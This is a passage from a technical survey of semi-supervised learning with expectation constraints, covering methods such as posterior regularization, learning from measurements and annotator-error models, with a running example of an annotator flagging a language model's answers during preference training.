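Computing the covariance can be slow because it requires the average of the product $\phi f_i$. This takes little extra computation in a classifier with one label per document. In a model that labels every word of a sentence, $\phi$ may concern one word while $f_i$ concerns a pair of neighbours elsewhere, so training has to track three labels together. Mann and McCallum, in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (2008), found a way to do this in time proportional to the cube of the number of labels, compared with the square for ordinary inference. This exact calculation isn't possible for a language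 model, so a developer would have to estimate the covariance from sampled answers.

### How hard each penalty pushes

The running example shows how much the annotator's flags influence the policy under these penalties. Let $L(\theta)$ be minus the KL divergence from the reference model, and suppose the policy can represent any distribution. The solution then has the same exponential form as the projection, with a multiplier equal to the slope of the penalty at the final flag rate $m$. That slope is $w(m-b)$ for the squared distance and $w(m-b)/\big(m(1-m)\big)$ for the KL distance. The table uses weights that give all three penalties the same result when the annotator works normally, then shows what happens when the annotator malfunctions and flags 90% of the reference model's answers.

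| Penalty, with a target of 10% | Multiplier, normal annotator | Final flag rate | Multiplier, faulty annotator | Final flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear price of 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Squared, $w=10$ | 1.0 | 20% | 2.7 | 37% |
| KL, $w=1.6$ | 1.0 | 20% | 2.3 | 46% |

With the faulty annotator, the squared penalty divides a flagged answer's odds by 15, the KL penalty by 10, and the linear penalty by 2.7. Like a strict bound, the squared and KL penalties push harder as the gap grows. The squared penalty's multiplier is capped at $0.9w$, but here that cap is 9.

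### Label proportions

Researchers first used these criteria to specify the share of examples expected to have each label. Mann and McCallum called this method expectation regularization in *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization* (2007). Their examples include guesses that 60% of the personal home pages at a university belong to students and that half the capitalised words in newswire text are part of a name.

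The experiments covered five tasks, including finding gene names in biomedical text and predicting protein structure. The classifier trained on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, with a KL penalty for departing from the overall label proportions. On the protein task, with only two labelled examples, the penalty raised accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1%, slightly above the 56.7% that the same classifier reached with 100 labelled examples and no penalty. With 1,000 labelled examples, the penalty made no difference. Other ways of using the unlabelled data could reduce accuracy. With 1,000 labelled examples, expectation-maximization lowered the accuracy of a simple generative model from 64.5% to 57.6%.

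These tests used the true proportions, computed from all the data, which a developer would not normally have. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, also tried proportions estimated from the same few labelled examples. The task was to label each word in apartment advertisements and bibliographic citations with its field, such as rent or author. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

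| Data | Labelled examples | No penalty | Estimated proportions | True proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 1 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| Advertisements | 10 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| Advertisements | 100 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Citations | 1 | 24.9 | 25.5 | 37.3 |
| Citations | 10 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| Citations | 100 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 |

With few labels, most of the benefit came from information missing from the labelled examples. An expectation constraint helps most when the average comes from a different, better source than the individual labels do.

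Mann and McCallum also deliberately supplied wrong proportions. In a task of finding names in news text, the largest of nine classes made up 84% of the cases. They added the same number of imaginary cases to every class, which flattened the proportions. When this lowered the largest class's apparent share to 80%, accuracy hardly changed, and at 61% it fell only slightly. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that the method tolerates a wrong target. But the test covered one kind of error on one dataset, and flattening never changes which class is the most common, so it provides little evidence about targets that put the wrong class first.

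A second test used proportions estimated from random samples. About 1,000 cases were enough for the name-finding task, but accuracy on a task with 44 parts of speech was still improving slightly at that sample size.

### Labelled words instead of labelled documents

A person who can't state label proportions may still know that a document containing "puck" is probably about hockey. Druck and colleagues call this a labelled feature. The constraint feature records which label the model gives to documents containing the word, and the target is the expected share of each label among those documents. The researchers assumed that 90% of the documents containing a word have the label the annotator chose for that word, rather than asking anyone for exact shares.

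They then compared labelling words with labelling documents. Three people each did both for three pairs of topics: IBM and Mac computers, medicine and space, and baseball and hockey. For each pair, a person saw 100 words and then 100 documents, and could skip any of them. The documents came second so that people already had some practice. The words came from an automatic clustering of the text, and the documents were the ones the current classifier was least certain about. The classifier that learned from labelled documents also used the unlabelled ones, through entropy regularization, which penalises uncertain predictions.

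Labelling words was on average 3.7 times faster than labelling documents, and the final classifiers were 1 percentage point more accurate. The difference was larger early on. For IBM and Mac, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. Three people are a small sample, though, and the accuracy of the classifier trained on documents fluctuated sharply from one half-minute to the next.

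The annotators were much less precise with words than with documents. The researchers checked the word labels against an automatic labeller that had access to the true labels of all the documents and accepted only the most informative words. By that standard, 62% of the annotators' word labels were correct, while 95% of their document labels were correct. Many of the words it rejected were moderately relevant. The classifiers still learned well, even though more than a third of the constraints failed the check.

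More accurate targets help when there is little else to learn from. Mann and McCallum (2008) trained a model on apartment advertisements using 33 words with known majority labels and no fully labelled advertisements. Accuracy was 68.3% when they assumed that 99% of each word's occurrences had its majority label, and 73.0% when they measured the shares from about 2,500 hand-labelled occurrences. Adding 100 fully labelled advertisements shrank the difference to 0.4 points. Using more constraints also helped, even though each was less precise. With 1,000 labelled occurrences in either case, 99 words gave nearly 76% accuracy and 33 words gave 72%.

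### Many models match the same average

Suppose that 25 of 100 documents are about politics. A classifier can match this share by labelling any 25 documents as politics, and there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ ways to choose them. It can also give every document a 25% chance of being about politics. The gap between the predicted and target shares is then zero, and so is the gradient of the penalty, although the classifier has learned nothing about any individual document.

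Mann and McCallum report that training occasionally ends in this second kind of solution. With target shares of 50%, 35% and 15%, the model predicts exactly those probabilities for every input. The first label is then always the most probable, so every input receives it. The objective isn't convex, so training can settle in a poor solution even when a better one exists.

They considered matching the shares of the winning labels rather than the average probabilities, but a count of winners has no useful gradient. Instead, in tasks with more than two labels, they divided the model's scores by a temperature of 0.1, which makes the predictions more extreme. Scores that would have given 50%, 35% and 15% now give 97%, 3% and almost nothing, which is far from the target. This pushes the model to match the target by giving different labels to different inputs. However, the model can still return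 to the flat solution by making its scores a tenth as large.

Another remedy is to add entropy regularization. On its own, a model can minimise entropy by confidently giving every input the same label. The proportions rule out that solution, and the entropy term discourages flat predictions. The combination helped on only two of the five tasks. On protein structure, it raised accuracy from 65.4% to 66.3%.

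For labelled words, Druck and colleagues relied on a prior that penalises the sum of the squared weights. If "puck" and "goal" occur together and need a combined weight of 2, the penalty is 2 when each word gets a weight of 1, and 4 when "puck" gets all the weight. The prior therefore favours models that spread the weight, and these can also classify documents that contain only "goal".

None of these remedies identifies which outputs are right. That information has to come from labelled examples, other constraints or the similarity between inputs. McCallum and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their experiments the expectation terms did not determine the parameters by themselves. In preference training, the reference model can supply much of the missing information, because the penalty for moving away from it disfavours most of the policies that match the target expectations.

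### Alternating projections

Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, avoided the covariance by bringing back an auxiliary distribution. With no labelled data and no prior, their method minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)+U\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\phi]\big)$$

over both $q$ and $\theta$, where $U$ is a penalty for missing the target.

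This is the objective of posterior regularization with penalized slack, and training alternates between the same two steps, projecting and refitting. Bellare and colleagues derived it from the principle of maximum entropy. They mostly used a squared penalty for $U$, so the multiplier grows with the gap.

The refitting step matches the averages of the model features, so it requires only the difference $\mathbb{E}_q[f_i]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f_i]$. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is small, this difference is approximately $-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,f_i)$, so the model moves in nearly the same direction as under a direct penalty, without computing the covariance.

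The two methods performed about equally well on documents with labelled words. Alternating projections did significantly better in three of ten comparisons and the direct penalty in two. With the same constraints, the direct penalty was more accurate on the apartment advertisements, at 66.6% against 61.2%. Adding a constraint that 90% of neighbouring words should share a label raised the accuracy of alternating projections to 68.1%. A direct penalty on pairs of labels would have taken time proportional to the fourth power of the number of labels, which for the 11 labels in this task is roughly 121 times as long as alternating projections.

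### When $q$ meets the constraint and the model does not

The auxiliary distribution $q$ can reduce the penalty for a violation without any change in the model. Choosing $q=p_\theta$ gives a total of $U(\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi])$, the direct penalty, so the total at the best $q$ is no larger. *Rich Prior Knowledge in Learning for NLP* (Druck, Ganchev and Graça) accordingly describes posterior regularization as an approximation to the direct penalty. In the running example, with a linear penalty of weight 1, the reference model's direct penalty is 0.30. The best $q$ lowers the total to 0.19, although the model's own flag rate is still 40%.

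Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, argue that this can defeat the constraint's purpose. They study models that explain both a document and its label by a hidden variable, such as the document's topic. During training, $q$ can use the label to choose the topic, which makes it easy to meet the constraint that topics should predict labels. A new document has no label, so the model may choose the wrong topic for it.

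Hughes and colleagues give an example with six points on a line, at 1 to 6, of which 2, 4 and 5 are positive. The model has two bell-shaped clusters. If training weights the labels heavily, it assigns all the positive points to one cluster and the negative points to the other. These clusters overlap so much that predicting labels from the positions alone gives two errors. A better model has a narrow cluster for 4 and 5 and misclassifies only 2. Training through $q$ doesn't favour this model because it never measures how well the positions alone predict the labels. Hughes and colleagues instead constrain the model's predictions from the document alone, which they call prediction-constrained training.

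A language model could run into the same problem if the annotator knows more than the model. Suppose the annotator checks dates in an encyclopedia. On the training prompts, $q$ can favour answers with the right dates, but a model that hasn't learned the dates will still guess on new prompts. A direct penalty measures the model's own flag rate, so $q$ can't satisfy the constraint while the model violates it. But the penalty can't supply the missing knowledge, and training might lower the flag rate by teaching the model to avoid dates altogether.

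## Learning from measurements: treating a constraint as a noisy observation

In posterior regularization and generalized expectation criteria, the developer chooses how heavily to penalise a missed target. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, derive the penalty from an assumption about how wrong the target may be. They treat the target as a noisy observation of the unseen correct outputs.

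Their model starts with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over the parameters. Each input $X_i$ has a hidden correct output $Y_i$, which follows the distribution $p_\theta(Y_i\mid X_i)$. A measurement adds up a constraint feature over all $n$ hidden outputs, with some error $W$:

$$\tau=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(X_i,Y_i)+W.$$

Write $\phi(X,Y)$ for the sum and $p_N$ for the probability distribution of the noise. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the parameters:

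$$p(\theta\mid\tau,X)\ \propto\ p(\theta)\sum_Y p_\theta(Y\mid X)\;p_N\big(\tau\mid\phi(X,Y)\big).$$

Parameters become more probable if they favour sets of outputs that would have produced a value near $\tau$. In the running example, the hidden output for each prompt is a good answer, and $\tau$ is the number of good answers that the annotator would flag. The developer expects $\tau$ to be about 100 for 1,000 prompts.

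### What counts as a measurement

Liang and colleagues' main task was the labelling of words in apartment advertisements, which Mann and McCallum had also used. Very different kinds of information about these labels fit the same equation:

| Information | What the constraint feature counts | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| A fully labelled ad | 1 if this ad has a particular labelling | 1 for the correct labelling, 0 for all others |
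| A partly labelled ad | 1 if this ad's first word has the label "features" | 1 or 0 |
| A labelled word | Occurrences of "bedroom" with the label "size" | For example, 90% of the word's occurrences |
| Label proportions | All words with the label "size" | Their total number |
| A preference between labels | Words labelled "features" minus words labelled "availability" | Zero or more |

To say that "features" is the most common label, a developer would add one preference for each of the other labels. Each preference records a difference in counts of zero, with noise that can take any value from $-n$ to 0, where $n$ is the number of words, so the true difference lies between 0 and $n$. Similarly, the upper bound "at most 100 flagged answers" is a measurement of 50 with an error of up to 50 in either direction.

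Some measured values come from data, for example when a person labels an ad. Others are pseudo-measurements, which a person sets by hand to express a belief, such as the belief that at least 95% of examples are positive. The target of 100 flags is a pseudo-measurement because the developer calculated it from the annotator's error rate and never saw the 1,000 good answers.

The mathematics is the same for both kinds. Liang and colleagues compare pseudo-measurements to the imaginary observations statisticians use to express prior beliefs. Someone who starts with five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails, then sees eight heads in ten real tosses, will estimate the chance of heads at 65% instead of 80%. Giving a belief too little noise is like adding thousands of imaginary tosses, so that real data barely changes the estimate.

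### The noise distribution as a statement of trust

The developer expresses how much they trust a measurement by choosing the distribution of its noise. Under box noise, all errors up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ are equally likely and larger ones are impossible. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Under Laplace noise, the likelihood of an error falls by a constant factor with each additional unit of size.

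The negative logarithm of the noise density acts as a penalty $h(u)$ on an error of size $u$. In the dual problem, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the unknown, it becomes

$$h^*(\lambda)=\max_u\,\{\lambda u-h(u)\}.$$

For box noise, $h$ is zero within the tolerance and infinite outside it, so the maximum is $\varepsilon|\lambda|$. With several measurements the penalties add up to $\sum_j\varepsilon_j|\lambda_j|$. The penalty keeps a multiplier at zero unless the model's expected count differs from the measured value by more than the tolerance.

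The table shows each kind of noise applied to 1,000 answers and a measured value of 100 flags, with the reference model held fixed. The faulty annotator flags 90% of the reference model's answers instead of 40%.

| Noise | Penalty on an error $u$ | Dual penalty | Multiplier, normal annotator | Multiplier, faulty annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, $\varepsilon=50$ | 0 up to $\varepsilon$, then infinite | $\varepsilon\lvert\lambda\rvert$ | 1.33 | 3.93 |
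| Gaussian, $s=10$ | $u^2/2s^2$ | $s^2\lambda^2/2$ | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Laplace, price 1 | $\lvert u\rvert$ | 0, with $\lvert\lambda\rvert\le 1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Box noise thus reproduces slack with a limit, Gaussian noise the squared penalty, and Laplace noise the linear price that caps the multiplier.

The developer can use this to calculate the penalty's weight. An annotator that flags each good answer independently with probability 10% will flag an average of 100 in 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. The Gaussian row therefore describes an annotator whose false-flag rate the developer knows exactly. If the developer is unsure of that rate by 3 percentage points, the standard deviation rises to about 31, and the projection lowers the flag rate only to 34%, instead of 20%. The fixed reference model predicts 400 flags, give or take about 15, so an imprecise measurement of 100 can't change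 the result much.

The assumed noise should also be larger when annotators share errors. If ten annotators made independent errors, the standard deviation of their average would be a single annotator's standard deviation divided by 3.2. The ten judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were only as informative as 3.5 independent ones, so the divisor would be 1.9.

Liang and colleagues require noise whose log-density is concave, which keeps the computation manageable. With such noise, the pull towards the measured value never weakens as the gap grows. But a developer who sees an annotator suddenly flag 90% of answers may reasonably decide that the annotator is broken and ignore it. To model that decision, the noise distribution would have to give very large errors more probability than a log-concave density allows. Laplace noise comes closest, because its pull stays constant as the gap grows.

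### From exact inference to a workable objective

The exact posterior is usually too expensive to compute, because the measurement links all the outputs. If the total is exactly 100 flags, whether one answer can be flagged depends on all the others. Liang and colleagues simplify the problem in four steps:

1. Replace the joint posterior over outputs and parameters with a distribution $q(Y)$ and a single value of $\theta$. This is a mean-field approximation, which treats the two as independent. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)+\mathbb{E}_q[h(\tau-\phi(X,Y))]-\ln p(\theta)$.
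2. Take the average before applying the penalty, so that the middle term becomes $h(\tau-\mathbb{E}_q[\phi(X,Y)])$. Because $h$ is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that this is never larger than the original term.
3. Solve for $q$ using duality. The answer is the exponential projection from posterior regularization, with one multiplier per measurement.
4. Search for a saddle point, a minimum in $\theta$ and a maximum in $\lambda$:

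$$\min_\theta\max_\lambda\;\Big\{-\lambda\tau-\sum_i\ln Z_i(\lambda,\theta)-h^*(\lambda)-\ln p(\theta)\Big\},\qquad Z_i=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid X_i)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(X_i,y)}.$$

Training alternates between small steps in $\lambda$, which bring the averages under $q$ closer to the measured values, and small steps in $\theta$, which bring the model closer to $q$.

Keeping a single value of $\theta$ discards all uncertainty about the parameters. Ten labelled ads and ten thousand could lead to the same $\theta$, and the result would not show how much evidence supported it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the approximation useless for estimating parameters, but they defend it because their goal is accurate prediction.

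Averaging before penalising also loses information. In the earlier example of 100 documents, a model that gives every document a 25% chance of being about politics gives a count of exactly 25 a probability of 9%. A model that gives 25 of the documents a 100% chance and the rest 0% gives that count a probability of 100%. The exact likelihood favours the second model by a factor of 11, whereas the simplified penalty treats the two alike.

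We can avoid this simplification for yes-or-no labels. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows how to compute the exact probability of a count using dynamic programming. The calculation can go through the documents one at a time, updating the probability of each possible running total. It also gives the probability that the count lies within an interval, which box noise requires.

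An exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, note that for groups of 64 examples and ten labels, the best exact method needs on the order of $64^9$ operations, or about $10^{16}$. They instead require the model to match a set of averages for each group: the share of each label, and also the share of pairs, triples and larger sets of examples with each combination of labels.

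On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using sets of up to eight examples raised average accuracy from 79.7% to 84.2% with random groups. The gain was 0.5 points for groups of 16 and almost 9 points for groups of 64. Ma and colleagues calculated the proportions from the true labels, so these gains may not carry over to counts from an unreliable annotator.

*FastBUS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses running totals and similar summaries to infer hidden labels from many kinds of imprecise information, including noisy labels and proportions. It processes whole batches together, which made training up to 480 times faster than with other general methods.

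### Four methods as approximations of one model

Ganchev and colleagues showed that the main methods for learning from constraints are successive approximations of the measurement model. Each adds a different term to the ordinary training objective $L(\theta)$. The last two columns of the table give the value of that term in a small example, where an exact measurement shows that one of two documents is about politics. The undecided model gives each document a 50% chance of being about politics, and the decided model gives them chances of 90% and 10%. Higher values are better.

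| Method | Term added to $L(\theta)$ | Undecided | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements, exact | $\ln\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[p_N(\tau\mid\phi)]$ | −0.69 | −0.20 |
| Generalized expectation | $\ln p_N(\tau\mid\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\phi])$ | 0 | 0 |
| Posterior regularization | $\max_q\{\ln p_N(\tau\mid\mathbb{E}_q[\phi])-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_\theta)\}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint-driven learning | $\max_Y\{\ln p_N(\tau\mid\phi)+\ln p_\theta(Y\mid X)\}$ | −1.39 | −0.21 |

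Generalized expectation moves the average inside the noise model. Posterior regularization introduces the auxiliary distribution $q$, and constraint-driven learning restricts $q$ to a single labelling. This restriction restores the preference for models that make confident predictions, but training can then fix on a wrong labelling early.

### Constraint-driven learning

In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) first train a model on a few labelled examples. They then search for the highest-scoring labellings of each unlabelled example, where the score is the model's log-probability minus a penalty $\rho$ for every violation of a rule. They retrain the model on the best labelling, or on the best 50 with equal weight, and repeat the cycle five times. To prevent drift, they make each new model a weighted average that includes the original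 one.

Here the developer sets the penalty for each violation directly. It multiplies a labelling's odds by a fixed factor and, like a fixed deduction from a reward, doesn't shrink as violations become rarer. For apartment ads, Chang and colleagues set $\rho=\ln 10\approx 2.3$, so each violation divides the odds by ten. For bibliographic citations, they used a penalty that divides the odds by 10,000. They intended the penalty as a rough estimate of how rarely a rule fails, tuned it on separate data and used the same value for every rule in a task. They chose not to learn it during training because they did not want the data to override their prior knowledge.

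Chang and colleagues also tested whether trusting a constraint partially works better than trusting it completely. One of their rules for ads was that the field can change only at a punctuation mark or a new line, which some correctly labelled ads violate. With 100 labelled ads, a model without constraints reached 76.3% accuracy. Forbidding violations raised this to 78.7%, and applying the finite penalty instead raised it to 80.6%.

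Samdani, Chang and Roth (2012), in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, connect constraint-driven learning with posterior regularization through a parameter $\gamma$. The projection becomes

$$q(y)\ \propto\ p_\theta(y)^{1/\gamma}\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)/\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives posterior regularization, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero, $q$ concentrates on the best-scoring labelling. In English–French word alignment with 10,000 sentence pairs, the error rate was 10.6% at $\gamma=1$, 14.8% at $\gamma=0$ and 9.1% at an intermediate value chosen using 50 labelled pairs. But lowering $\gamma$ changes the effect of a cap on the multiplier $\lambda$. At $\gamma=0.5$, the same $\lambda$ shifts the log-odds twice as far as it does at $\gamma=1$, although the model's own log-odds also count double.

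Comparisons between these methods often mix the effect of the constraints with that of the underlying model. Bellare and colleagues reported that alternating projections beat constraint-driven learning by 3 to 6 percentage points on citations. But with 20 labelled citations, constraints raised their model by 5.3 points, from 79.8% to 85.1%, and Chang and colleagues' weaker model by 9.3 points, from 70.1% to 79.4%. Bellare and colleagues' lead therefore came from starting with a better model.

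### Results on apartment advertisements

Liang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 apartment ads, using between 10 and 100 fully labelled ads and 33 labelled words, three for each field. For each word, they supplied the frequency of its most common label. The table gives the percentage of words labelled correctly in 100 test ads.

| Method | 10 labelled ads | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-driven learning | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.7 |
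| Generalized expectation | 74.6 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Measurements, labelled ads only | 67.7 | 75.6 | 81.5 |
| Measurements, with 33 labelled words | 71.4 | 76.5 | 82.5 |

The measurement method did worst with few labelled ads and best with 100. Liang and colleagues took its larger gains from extra labels as a sign that it combines the two kinds of information more effectively. The labelled words added 3.7 points with 10 labelled ads but only 1.0 with 100.

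The results for constraint-driven learning are not directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues used a different kind of model and a different list of rules, and applied the rules again when labelling the test ads. Without that extra step, their method reached 70.9%, 74.8% and 78.6%, below the measurement method at every size.

The experiment also didn't test tolerance for an unreliable source. Although Ganchev and colleagues describe it as using box noise, Liang and colleagues say they assumed zero measurement noise, which makes the tolerance zero and leaves the multipliers without a penalty. They estimated the word frequencies from all 100 labelled ads, even for the tests that otherwise used only 10, and applied them to the remaining ads as if they were exact. If a word had occurred 20 times in those 100 ads, 18 times with the same label, the estimate of 90% would have had a standard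 error of about 7 percentage points. A tolerance could have allowed for such errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have improved accuracy.

### Choosing what to measure next

A measurement model can also help decide which information to collect. Liang and colleagues define the value of a measurement as the expected accuracy of the resulting predictions minus the cost of obtaining it. Since nobody knows the result in advance, their algorithm simulates it. For each candidate measurement, it draws possible outputs from the current $q$, computes the result the measurement would give for them, and retrains the model on that result. It then uses the new model's own probabilities to estimate its accuracy on held-out inputs, and averages these estimates over the simulations. It selects the candidate with the highest value.

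They tried this on an artificial task with four labels, 100 unlabelled examples and equal costs for all measurements. The full algorithm was slightly more accurate than a simpler rule that chooses the example or word whose labels the model is most uncertain about. Both did much better than random choice. Because the full algorithm requires so much retraining, they used only the simpler rule for part-of-speech tagging, where it again beat random choice. Asking about the most frequent words did worse than random choice, probably because those words were too similar to one another.

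In principle, the same calculation could compare a cheap, noisy classifier with an expensive human check, because noisier simulated results would change the predictions less. But the estimate of future accuracy comes from the model being trained. If an unreliable annotator has already made that model confident in a wrong prediction, the algorithm will assign little value to the human check that could correct it.

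## Turning an annotator's error rate into a constraint

A measurement model can allow for error in a target. When an annotator supplies the target, a natural starting point is how often the annotator is wrong. The annotator in the running example misjudges about 20% of the reference model's answers, so a classifier trained on its verdicts to recognise bad answers should be free to disagree with it about that often.

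Measuring an annotator's error rate seems to require the true labels, which the developer lacks. Some methods infer the rate from how often annotators agree with one another, which requires assumptions about how their errors arise. Others take an upper limit η on the rate from an expert or a small labelled sample, and assume nothing else about the errors.

### Modelling the hidden label

The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model of annotators' errors in 1979. An and Dasgupta (2024), in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method*, analyse its simplest version, in which annotator $j$ is right with a fixed probability $a_j$. Given the true label, each annotator's errors are independent of the others'. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, each verdict then shifts the log-odds of the true label by

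$$\ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}.$$

An annotator that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, so it outweighs two annotators with accuracies of 70% and 60%, whose weights together add up to 1.25.

The annotators' accuracies are unknown, so expectation-maximization estimates them together with the labels. It starts from the majority vote and estimates each annotator's accuracy as how often the annotator agrees with that vote. It then recomputes the label probabilities, weighting each annotator according to its estimated accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

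We can infer annotators' accuracy from how often they agree only if their errors are independent. Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of cases. If every pair among three independent annotators agrees 68% of the time, and all three do better than chance, each must be 80% accurate. But if the annotators share many of their errors and agree in 90% of cases, the same calculation gives an accuracy of 95%, although they are still right only 80% of the time.

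Shared errors also distort the vote. When two independent annotators with 80% accuracy give the same label, the odds that it is right are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second copies the first, the probability is still 80%.

Snorkel, a widely used software package, applies this approach to hand-written labelling rules. It estimates the hidden labels from the rules' outputs, then trains a classifier on the estimates. The underlying method, data programming, can include dependencies between annotators, but someone has to specify or learn them. An and Dasgupta cite a finding that adding too many dependencies made the predictions worse. Agrawal and colleagues object that domain experts can rarely check such assumptions but may well have an idea of how often a rule fails.

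### The worst labelling that fits the bounds

Balsubramani and Freund proposed in 2015 to consider every labelling consistent with what the developer knows about the annotators' accuracies, and to prepare for the worst one. An and Dasgupta study a version of this method as a game. The developer knows a range for each annotator's accuracy and for how common each label is. A learner assigns a probability to every possible label for each case, and an adversary then picks the labelling that gives the learner the greatest loss while staying consistent with those ranges. The loss for each case is minus the log of the probability the learner gave to the label the adversary picked.

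With one annotator and an error rate of exactly 20%, the adversary can choose which fifth of the labels are wrong. A learner that gives each of the annotator's labels a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.64. With a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.50, which is the lowest the learner can guarantee.

An and Dasgupta prove that the learner's best choice is always the consistent labelling with maximum entropy. This is also the consistent labelling closest in KL divergence to a model that assigns every label equal probability, so the worst-case method is the projection from posterior regularization applied to that uniform model.

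The solution is a weighted vote of the same form as Dawid and Skene's, but the weights are set differently. In a small example from their paper, two annotators label the same 22 cases. The first is right in 16 of them and the second in 12, and they make the same mistake slightly more often than chance would predict. The table shows how often the first annotator is right, and the probability each method assigns to that annotator's label when given both annotators' exact accuracies.

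| Verdicts | Cases | First annotator right | Dawid–Skene formula | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 14 | 71% | 76% | 71% |
| Different | 8 | 75% | 69% | 75% |

The Dawid–Skene formula counts the second annotator's agreement as evidence for the first annotator's label, because the second annotator is right more than half the time. In these data, that agreement is weak evidence against the label. The worst-case method gives the second annotator a weight of −0.09, compared with 1.01 for the first. Expectation-maximization would not converge to the right probabilities even if it started from them, because its next round would change them from 71% and 75% to 76% and 69%.

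An and Dasgupta use this example to prove that the simplest Dawid–Skene model, fitted by expectation-maximization, is not consistent. By a consistent method they mean one that can reach the best available weighted vote on every problem. The worst-case method is consistent in this sense. As the intervals shrink to the exact rates, its predictions converge to the weighted vote that is closest in KL divergence to the true label probabilities. If every annotator labels every case and the labels are equally common, the remaining distance per case is at most

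$$2\sum_j \varepsilon_j\,|w_j|,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is half the width of annotator $j$'s interval and $w_j$ is its weight in the best vote. In the example, intervals of 5 percentage points either way guarantee a distance of at most 0.11 nats.

The theorem doesn't show that worst-case methods are always better. It requires every interval to contain the true rate, so the developer needs some labelled cases, while the Dawid–Skene method needs none. The best weighted vote may also be poor.

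The paper's tests on ten datasets show both limits. In these tests, the worst-case method estimated its intervals from 100 labelled examples. It had the lowest average loss, or tied for the lowest, on eight datasets, but it was designed to limit that loss. It mislabelled fewer cases than majority vote on six datasets, the same share on one and more on three. On fetal heart recordings it mislabelled 3%, against 40% for Dawid–Skene and 35% for majority vote. On YouTube comments it mislabelled 24%, against 19% for majority vote. Even with exact error rates, the best weighted vote mislabelled 36% of the cases in a breast cancer dataset, which had only three annotators.

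The worst case can also guide the training of a classifier directly. Arachie and Huang (2018), in *Adversarial Label Learning*, train a classifier with parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat y}\ \mathrm{error}(p_\theta,\hat y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{error}(g_j,\hat y)\le\eta_j\ \text{ for every annotator } j.$$

Here $g_j$ stands for annotator $j$'s labels and $\hat y$ for the labelling that the adversary chooses. If the error bounds are true, the correct labelling is one of the adversary's options. The classifier's real error on the training cases therefore can't exceed its maximum error over those options, which is the quantity that training reduces.

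Arachie and Huang's motivating example is a diabetes classifier that learns from two signs, obesity and high blood pressure. The two often occur together, so a vote would count some evidence twice. In the worst-case method, an exact copy of an annotator repeats an existing constraint, so the adversary's options don't change. Arachie and Huang illustrate this with two cases and two annotators that disagree about the first case. The solution contradicts the second annotator's label for that case, and adding two noisy copies of that annotator doesn't change the solution.

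### A random labelling that fits the bounds

Preparing for the worst labelling can be too pessimistic, and it requires training against an adversary. In *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2020) instead look for any labelling that gives each annotator its stated error rate, which they treat as an exact value rather than an upper limit. Their method starts from random label probabilities and adjusts them, keeping each between 0 and 1, to reduce the squared gaps between each annotator's stated number of errors and the number those probabilities imply. It then averages the probabilities from three random starts and trains an ordinary classifier on them.

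Choosing a consistent labelling at random is reasonable only if all of them are fairly close to the truth. Arachie and Huang prove a lower bound on how far each consistent labelling must be from the one that is wrong everywhere. The bound tends to rise as annotators provide different information and as their error rates move away from 50%. Redundant annotators neither help nor harm the results.

They tested this with ten artificial annotators. In one version, nine were noisy copies of a single annotator that was right only 50–60% of the time. In the other, all ten made independent errors and were right 60–70% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the final classifiers on new cases.

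| Method | Noisy copies | Independent annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.4% | 92.5% |
| Data programming | 50.4% | 97.8% |
| Random consistent labelling, assumed error rate of 40% | 63.0% | 97.8% |
| Random consistent labelling, true error rates | 67.5% | 98.5% |

Data programming assumed independence in both versions. When the assumption held, it did as well as the constrained method did with a rough guess at the error rates, but otherwise it did no better than majority vote, which was close to chance.

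### The labelling closest to the model

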